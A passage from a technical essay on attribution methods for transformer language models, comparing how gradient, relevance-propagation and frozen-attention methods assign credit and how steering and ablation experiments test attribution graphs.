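$$\Delta L \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right|_{\text{corr}}$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every activation in the model. Nanda calculates that estimating the effects for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster this way than making the swaps one by one. When he tried it in GPT-2 Small on sentences about John and Mary, the estimates were bad for the first MLP layer but good for queries, keys and attention patterns, so saturation didn't ruin those.

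AtP\*, a 2024 refinement of attribution patching, deals with saturation by recomputing the softmax for the changed query or key and using derivatives only from the attention weights onwards. In the toy head, removing the query feature lowers the weight from 0.881 to 0.5, and each unit of weight is worth 3, so the estimated effect is 1.14. This is exact because the toy head has nothing nonlinear after the softmax. In a real model, AtP\* still uses derivatives to approximate the effect of later layers.

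### Credit that vanishes in the normalization

We can do the same calculation for the normalization scale, using the earlier stream (3, 4) and its three components. The gradient column shows each component multiplied by the derivative of the logit, now with the scale free to change.

| Component | Frozen scale (DLA) | Full gradient | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0 | −0.384 | −0.400 |
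| (1, 0) | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.153 |
| (2, 0) | 0.400 | 0.256 | 0.357 |
| Sum | 0.600 | 0 | 0.110 |

The gradient gives a nonzero attribution to the component that acts only through the scale, while DLA gives it zero. DLA is more accurate for (2, 0). The gradient's attributions add up to zero, as did the effects of shrinking each component slightly.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that this happens in every LayerNorm. Only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the credit arriving at a LayerNorm's output reaches its input, where $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the vector's entries and $\epsilon$ is tiny. In an attention head, they find that the credit can grow instead. The excess depends on twice the attention-weighted covariance between scores and values. In the toy head that covariance is 0.63, and twice that is the whole difference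 between 3.90 and 2.64.

The two distortions don't cancel. On a model that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the gradient attributions was almost anticorrelated with the score they were meant to explain.

### The case for conservation

Ali and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network. Each layer must pass on exactly as much "relevance" as it received, a requirement called conservation. To restore conservation, they treat attention weights and normalization scales as constants. Attribution graphs freeze the same quantities with the same stop-gradients. Ali and colleagues note that the query side of a head then gets no relevance.

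They tested the idea on nine datasets, mostly of short texts to classify by sentiment or emotion. Starting from a text of blank placeholders, they restored the words in order of attributed relevance and tracked the probability of the correct class. A good ordering raises the probability early, which gives a score closer to 1. Averaged over the nine datasets, their results are:

| Treated as constant | Average score |
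|---|---|
| Nothing (full gradient) | 0.728 |
| Attention weights | 0.737 |
| Normalization scales | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.783 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from freezing the normalization scales. Freezing only the attention weights made little difference, and on IMDB film reviews it lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. So these experiments are good evidence for freezing normalization but weak evidence for freezing attention. They also test only how the attributions rank the words. Finding the words that express a sentiment may also depend less on attention than finding the right answer among several options does.

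Conservation itself is a questionable standard if the aim is to predict removal effects, which needn't add up to the logit.

### Splitting a product in half

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that a method which ignores the attention weights is unfaithful to the model. Their solution is to divide the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Half of a head's relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights. A linear approximation of the softmax carries the second half back to the scores $s_j$:

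$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

Here $R$ is the relevance of the quantity in its subscript. Each score is also a product, so its relevance is split equally between the query and the key.

In the toy head, the value feature and the attention weight get 1.32 each. The softmax rule passes on only 0.31 of the weight's 1.32, which leaves 0.16 each for the query and key features. The three features total 1.64, and the missing 1.01 belongs to the constant term of the linear approximation, which doesn't come from any feature. The rules therefore don't conserve relevance in this example, although *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says that they do so locally.

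Achtibat et al. tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and on language models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. A paper by You et al. questions both its rule for products and the benefit of propagating attributions through the softmax.

They object to the product rule because its result depends on the order of multiplication. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, splitting each product's attribution equally between its two factors gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in either case. An attention head is nested in the same way, with the query and key inside the brackets and the value outside,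 so the value's larger share partly reflects where the brackets are.

To test whether this matters with real data, You et al. built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied in different orders. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlation with the effect of removing each pixel was close to zero in both (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input, gave identical attributions for the two networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so independence from the order of multiplication does not guarantee that attributions match the effects of removing pixels.

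The objection applies to freezing too. Freezing the bracket gives all 24 to $x_3$ in $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but to $x_1$ in $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. The problem is less serious for both methods in a real attention head, because the softmax comes between the two products and we can't reorder them freely.

### Which agrees better with removing a word?

You et al. also compared AttnLRP with the frozen version in BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to classify sentiment. They masked one word at a time from attention and correlated the resulting change in the logit with that word's attribution.

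| Dataset | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| SST (single sentences) | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Freezing the attention weights predicts the effect of removing a word better, even though the model's attention does change when a word disappears. You et al. give two reasons. A softmax assigns nonzero weights even when all the scores are zero, so part of each weight is a default rather than a response to the input. A linear approximation can also miss the effect of removing a whole word, as it did in the toy head. On the SST sentences, freezing helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in early ones.

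The result is less clear than the SST figures suggest, because the advantage almost disappears on IMDB and even a correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained. On a different test, which removes words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 to 0.79) and the frozen version did better on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36). You et al. also acknowledge that masking words may take the model outside its usual range of inputs. Still, the comparison shows that adding a path for the missing causes can make attributions worse if the approximation along that path is poor.

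### RelP and ADAG

Circuit tracing has since adopted a mixture of these rules. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP) in 2025, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build attribution graphs whose nodes are the model's own MLP neurons. RelP stops gradients through queries and keys, so attention patterns stay frozen. In a gated MLP, it halves the gradient so that each of the two multiplied vectors gets half the credit, whereas Golden's calculation gave all the credit to one.

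RelP also treats an activation function as multiplication by a constant. Earlier LRP implementations for transformers, including Ali and colleagues', applied rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

Graphs built this way need no transcoders and therefore have no error nodes. On a given prompt, the contributions of the residual stream at any layer still add up to the logit. The graphs also take little enough compute to make in bulk. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs.

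ADAG then groups neurons that have similar sources and effects, and uses language models to describe the groups. On "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labeled "capital city first token", the answer became "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

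They also studied a prompt that got Llama to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of responses. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" and steer the model towards safety raised the rate to 88%, although 21% of the responses were then incoherent. Doubling the activations of a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%.

So the graphs find neurons that matter, but these experiments don't compare RelP with a version that includes attention. Arora and colleagues mention that one could add QK attributions to ADAG later.

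One of their findings also makes exact additivity look less valuable. When they attributed the activations of later-layer neurons to the input tokens, most of the credit went to the beginning-of-text marker. They suspect this is related to attention sinks, where heads place a lot of attention on the first token. They exclude the marker from their analysis, so the remaining contributions no longer add up to the neuron's activation.

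### Turning freezing into a dial

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lets the researcher choose how much credit goes through the value, key and query routes. The routes' weights add up to one, and the normalization scale stays fixed. If the value route gets all the weight, the result is frozen attribution. With the default weights of one half for values and a quarter each for queries and keys, the toy head's features get 1.32, 0.16 and 0.16, the same as with AttnLRP.

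They varied the weights on a set of prompts about facts, adjusting the two factors of gated MLPs together. Rankings of input tokens were best when 50–70% of the credit went through the content routes, while rankings of heads and neurons were best at only about 20%. Frozen attribution sends 100% of the credit through these routes, so on these prompts it gave content too much credit in both cases, and far too much for ranking heads and neurons. This is better evidence for including attention than the word-removal experiments provide, though the best setting depends on what one wants to rank.

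Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 sentences of the John and Mary type. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They put this down to some 900 heads with almost no effect. In a separate test on the same kind of sentence, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but simply ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9.

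LTP gives up additivity to include the softmax. Its attributions to the input missed the target logit by 73% on average. Gradient × input missed it by 101%, about what we would expect from Ali and colleagues' result if nearly all the credit vanishes in the normalization.

### Giving the pair its own share

All these methods have to divide an effect between features that produce it only together. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose giving such effects their own terms instead. They split a function into an average, a term for each input alone, a term for each pair, and so on. The interaction term for a pair is what remains after subtracting the average and the two separate terms.

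For an attention score, the function is the product $qk$. If $q$ and $k$ vary independently with averages $\bar q$ and $\bar k$, the split is

$$qk = \underbrace{\bar q\,\bar k}_{\text{average}} + \underbrace{(q-\bar q)\,\bar k}_{\text{query alone}} + \underbrace{\bar q\,(k - \bar k)}_{\text{key alone}} + \underbrace{(q-\bar q)(k-\bar k)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In the toy head, $q = 1$ and $k = 2$. If both averages are zero, the whole score of 2 comes from the interaction term, which agrees with QK attribution. If the averages are 0.5 and 1, each of the four terms is 0.5. The credit for the query alone therefore depends on which other inputs we compare it with.

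The same approach works for the logit. With zero as the baseline, the value feature alone contributes 1.5, because the head would copy half of it even without the other two features. The remaining 1.14 comes from all three features jointly, and no pair has a separate effect. If we need one number per feature, we can divide the joint term equally, which gives 1.88 to the value feature and 0.38 each to the query and key features. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives the same result.

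Unlike AttnLRP's halves, these shares don't depend on the order in which the network multiplies. But the number of possible terms doubles with every feature, so nobody could calculate them all for a full attribution graph. MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing several components together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects, which takes less computation. Removing the toy head's query and key features together has an effect of 1.14, while their separate effects add up to 2.28. The difference shows that the features interact, although with more than two components it wouldn't show which of them do.

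### Additivity, agreement with ablation, or cost

For the toy head, the methods give:

| Method | Value | Query | Key | Sum | Cost for $n$ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 2.64 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | One forward and one backward run |
| Full gradient | 2.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.90 | The same |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.64 | The same |
| Recomputed softmax (AtP\*) | 2.64 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 4.93 | The same, plus a softmax for each changed query or key |
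| Equal shares of interactions | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2.64 | Up to $2^n$ forward runs |
| Removal | 2.64 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 4.93 | $n + 1$ forward runs |

Frozen attribution is the only method here that preserves the total with little compute. Equal sharing also preserves it and gives the query and key some credit, but it takes too much compute for more than a handful of features. Recomputing the softmax is better for choosing which heads or features to ablate next, because it comes closest to the ablation's effect and the total doesn't matter for that choice. AttnLRP's numbers match neither the logit nor the removal effects in this example, so they can be justified only by how well they rank components in practice.

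## Do intervention experiments test frozen attributions or repeat their assumptions?

A researcher who removes a feature while holding the attention patterns at their recorded values builds one of the attribution's assumptions into the test. The experiment is therefore not a fully independent check when its result disagrees with the attribution. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in the steering experiments that support their attribution graphs, in which they set features to chosen values while the model ran. They acknowledge that their results leave out any changes that steering would have caused in the attention patterns.

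### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer transcoder feature is hard to steer because it writes to many layers. Simply changing its contribution at each of those layers as the model runs risks counting the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the layer-3 output may partly result from the layer-2 output. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and the direct change to layer 3 would add to that effect.

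Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which fixes the changed MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention patterns and the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ at each layer.
2. Choose a range of layers and a multiplier $m$ for the feature's activation $a_s$. At each layer in the range, replace the MLP output with $y^{\ell} + (m-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\ell}$, where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the feature writes there.
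3. Continue the run after the range. The later MLPs respond to the change, while the attention patterns keep their recorded values.

A multiplier of 0 removes the feature, while the −1 used for the acronym prompt reverses its sign and so makes twice as large a change.

Steering can't change the outputs of MLPs inside the range, because those outputs are fixed. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, steering can change a feature that reads the stream at layer 3, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 at least partly overwrite the effects of that change. The result therefore depends heavily on where the range ends. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph act mainly through letter features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range includes all of those letter features, suppressing "Analytics" can't affect the logit through them.

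The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range, so a change in one feature can change others. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features, and the errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it isolates the edges better.

### Direct edges confirm themselves

Suppose the range ends at the layer where a target feature $t$ reads the residual stream. With the attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, the change in the target's preactivation is

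$$\Delta h_t = (m-1)\, a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} r_t^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\ell} = (m-1)\, A_{s \to t}$$

This change in preactivation is the edge weight multiplied by a constant. If the edge has a weight of 1.5, removing the source must lower the preactivation by 1.5, and reversing the source's sign must lower it by 3. The same would be true of a badly trained transcoder, because the calculation uses only the features' vectors and quantities recorded from the original run.

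Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention's layer range ends at the target's layer. They mention freezing only attention patterns. If the model recomputes its normalization scales, the measured change can differ somewhat from the edge weight.

The experiments do test knock-on effects. Suppose feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises a token's logit. Inhibiting A lowers B by construction. Whether C and the logit also fall depends on the original model's MLPs, which might not respond as the transcoder does.

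Some of these results would have been hard to get by accident. Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, while the same reasoning, with 6 + 6, would suggest 92.

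Most of the tests were less specific. Ameisen and colleagues usually steered several features together and checked whether the effects had the right direction. They also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Choosing the range this way makes it easier to show that a mechanism exists, but biases estimates of its strength upwards.

### How well does influence predict ablation?

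Ameisen and colleagues also tested many features at once, using the influence scores from the pruning step. Let $E$ be the matrix of edge weights, scaled as for the completeness score, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence of every node on every other is then

$$B = E + E^2 + E^3 + \cdots = (I - E)^{-1} - I$$

The matrix $E$ holds direct edges, $E^2$ holds paths of two steps, and so on. For example, suppose node X supplies 10% of Z's input directly and 50% of Y's input, and Y supplies 40% of Z's input. The influence of X on Z is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. Influence on the output is the average of the logit rows of the matrix $B$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

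One experiment ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. A feature's influence on the logits predicted that change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. Influence also counts the longer paths through the graph, so those paths contain real information about a feature's effect on the output.

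They then compared the influence of one feature on another with the relative change in the second feature's activation when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. They used constrained patching over the first feature's layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary.

The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but some of the agreement may be automatic because it includes pairs with strong direct edges. A correlation calculated only for pairs without such edges would be a stronger test. Influence is also unsigned, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each effect, and a graph with the wrong sign on every edge would score just as well. Because the comparison uses rankings, it also doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

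Ameisen and colleagues point out that few pairs combined low influence with a large ablation effect. Causes missing from a frozen graph should appear among such pairs, because a feature that only directs attention has little or no influence in the graph but could have a large effect when removed. With attention also frozen during the ablation, removing such a feature has no effect, so the result matches the graph even if the feature matters in the model.

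### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. They made the same change to both at one token position and measured how the activations at each later layer differed from those of an unperturbed run. They tried changes in random directions, changes in the directions that features read, and changes to upstream features, which they consider the most realistic.

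One layer after the change, the responses of the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true response, predicting no response would give an error of 1. A predicted response of the right length that pointed about 37° away from the true one would give both of the observed values. The local replacement model's predictions are therefore useful but rough, even over a single layer.

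The differences grew over later layers. The direction of the response became gradually less accurate, while its size could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, and their squared error was lower at first but grew slightly faster.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the wrong sizes come from the normalization scales, which the local replacement model doesn't recompute. For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4), again with its length as the scale, and a feature reads the second entry. The feature receives 4/5 = 0.8. If a perturbation adds 8 to that entry, the stream becomes (3, 12), with a length of 12.4, and the feature receives 0.97. With the scale frozen at 5, it receives 2.4. The frozen model predicts an increase of 1.6, more than nine times the true increase of 0.17. Later features can respond to this oversized input with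 oversized outputs, so the error can grow from layer to layer.

This explanation fits a response with roughly the right direction but the wrong size, though they didn't test it separately. It also doesn't explain by itself why larger dictionaries do worse, because the frozen scales are the same for every dictionary. A direct test would be to freeze the scales in the original model too and see whether the sizes then match.

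Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both models, so the comparison provides no evidence about the missing QK causes. Removing a feature that acts only through attention would change the logit in neither model, so their results would match perfectly but both would be wrong about the feature's effect.

### Why ablation is often too weak

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed meaningfully, although setting a feature to zero might be expected to weaken the output noticeably if the feature has the role the graph assigns it. When they added features that were inactive on a prompt, they often used activations well above the features' normal range. In the acronym example, reversing the "say \_A" group had only a minor effect on the logit, and a clear effect required a multiplier of −5. That group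 contains one feature, compared with six in the "say D\_" group.

They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features have the roles they expect. One likely reason is that other features have the same effect and stay active. Transcoder errors could also contain part of the mechanism. The experiments fixed the attention patterns, so self-repair by redirecting attention can't be the reason, though later MLPs could still have compensated.

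Interventions with large multipliers give weaker evidence for a graph. An edge weight predicts the effect of setting a feature to zero. Multiplying the feature by −5 changes it six times as much, which may push the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. If the answer changes, the feature can affect it, but the result doesn't show that the feature contributed the amount given in the graph on the original run.

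The same problem affects replications on open models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used the library of that name to repeat the Dallas and Austin experiment on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). This is good evidence that the features can determine which state's capital the model names, but not that the edge weights are accurate.

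They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21 for this experiment. The library defaults to iterative patching and also offers a mode for direct effects. Their paper doesn't specify for any of these modes whether the model recomputes its attention patterns and normalization scales. Users need to know this if they want to test a graph and not only steer the model.

### What happens when attention can respond

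Freezing attention patterns can change the result of an intervention. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues steered some attention heads and let the others respond. When they froze the other heads' patterns instead, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads.

If self-repair is the reason, as they suspect, an experiment with frozen patterns can make a small group of heads look more decisive than it is. The comparison appears only in a footnote, for one prompt and without exact counts, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

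Freezing can also understate an effect. In the toy head whose source supplied both the key and the value, freezing overstated the effect of removing the source. But if position 2 held a value of −3 instead of 1, moving attention there would lower the logit further, so the frozen experiment would underestimate the effect.

Tests on changed prompts are harder to interpret. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few features from a Gemma-2-2B graph are enough to preserve the model's next token. It fixed the 3, 5 or 10 features with the largest contributions at multiples of their original activations and altered the prompt, for instance by adding a neutral prefix.

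| Features fixed | Same output, sentiment task | Same output, factual task |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 from the graph | 46% | 48% |
| Top 5 from the graph | 41% | 49% |
| Top 10 from the graph | 31% | 50% |
| Found by search | 92% | 93% |

The search tried features in order of their contributions and kept those that helped to preserve the output. For the sentiment task, it needed only 1.5 features on average. A large contribution is a poor guide to whether a feature can preserve the output by itself. But the search had an advantage because it optimized the quantity that the table reports, and an attribution graph doesn't measure sufficiency on other prompts. The prompt, the attention patterns and the feature values also changed together, so the results don't show that freezing caused the failures.

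Another option is to change the model's weights. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact stored in a model and then built graphs with the transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06, while neither changed much on neighboring prompts. The scores can therefore show that a transcoder no longer fits the model and that error nodes are making up the difference, but not whether the graph correctly predicts interventions.

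Some studies check features without intervening. For the prompt about the war, Goodfire compared each feature's logit attributions with the texts that activate it most, and the two often disagreed. The feature whose logit attributions did not depend on the starting year was most active before the largest year in a passage. Goodfire speculates that logit attribution misses interactions because it considers each feature in isolation. Removing the feature and letting the rest of the model respond would be a more informative check than a second attribution.

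### Unfreezing one quantity at a time

To find out where a graph's predictions go wrong, a researcher could remove the same feature repeatedly, each time letting a different frozen quantity respond. The starting point is the local replacement model with everything frozen. The changes are:

- **Attention patterns:** compute each head's scores and softmax from the changed residual stream.
- **Normalization scales:** recompute each scale from the changed stream.
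- **Transcoder errors:** use the original MLPs in place of the transcoder and its fixed errors. This is equivalent to recomputing the errors, because the reconstruction and its true error always add up to the MLP's output.

With all three changes, the local replacement model becomes the original model, and the experiment is an ordinary ablation. Every version gives exactly the original output when nothing is removed, so any difference between versions comes from how they respond to the removal.

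The effects of unfreezing the quantities one at a time may not add up to the whole error. To see this, take the toy head whose source supplies both the key and the value, with a value of 1 at position 2. Let the head's output be the first entry of a stream whose second entry is always 2, and let the logit be the first entry divided by the stream's length. The original logit is 2.76/3.41 = 0.81. Removing the source then gives:

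| Attention weights | Normalization scale | Remaining logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 0.12/3.41 | 0.775 |
| Recomputed | Frozen | 0.50/3.41 | 0.663 |
| Frozen | Recomputed | 0.12/2.00 | 0.750 |
| Recomputed | Recomputed | 0.50/2.06 | 0.567 |

The frozen prediction is too high by 0.208. Unfreezing only the attention weights removes 0.112 of this error, and unfreezing only the scale removes 0.025. The remaining 0.071 disappears only when both are unfrozen. In the original model, freezing only the attention weights introduces an error of 0.183, and freezing only the scale introduces 0.096. A careful experimenter would report both figures for each quantity, or the average over all orders of unfreezing. Three quantities have eight combinations of frozen and unfrozen, so this takes at most eight runs for each removed feature.

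The perturbation experiment by Ameisen and colleagues already covers part of this design. They froze attention in both models, but the original model could still use its own MLPs and, judging by their explanation of the wrong sizes, recompute its normalization scales. Their figures therefore combine the errors from normalization and from the transcoder. Two more runs, one for each source of error, would separate them. The versions of GPT-2 from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm would allow another check, because freezing the scales causes no error in those models.

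To test edge weights, the researcher should set features to zero instead of a negative multiple, record signed changes in the logit, and include features to which the graph gives no influence. This shouldn't take much compute, since PyPI's page for circuit-tracer lists transcoders for a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters. Hanna and colleagues say that users can make arbitrary interventions on the models the library loads.

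The acronym prompt would be a good first case because the experiment could test the suggestion that "National" acts mainly through attention. Removing its features with everything frozen should hardly change the logit of "DAG". If removing them clearly changes the logit once the attention patterns are unfrozen, the suggestion is right. If the logit doesn't change in any version of the experiment, either "National" contributed little or other components compensated for its removal.
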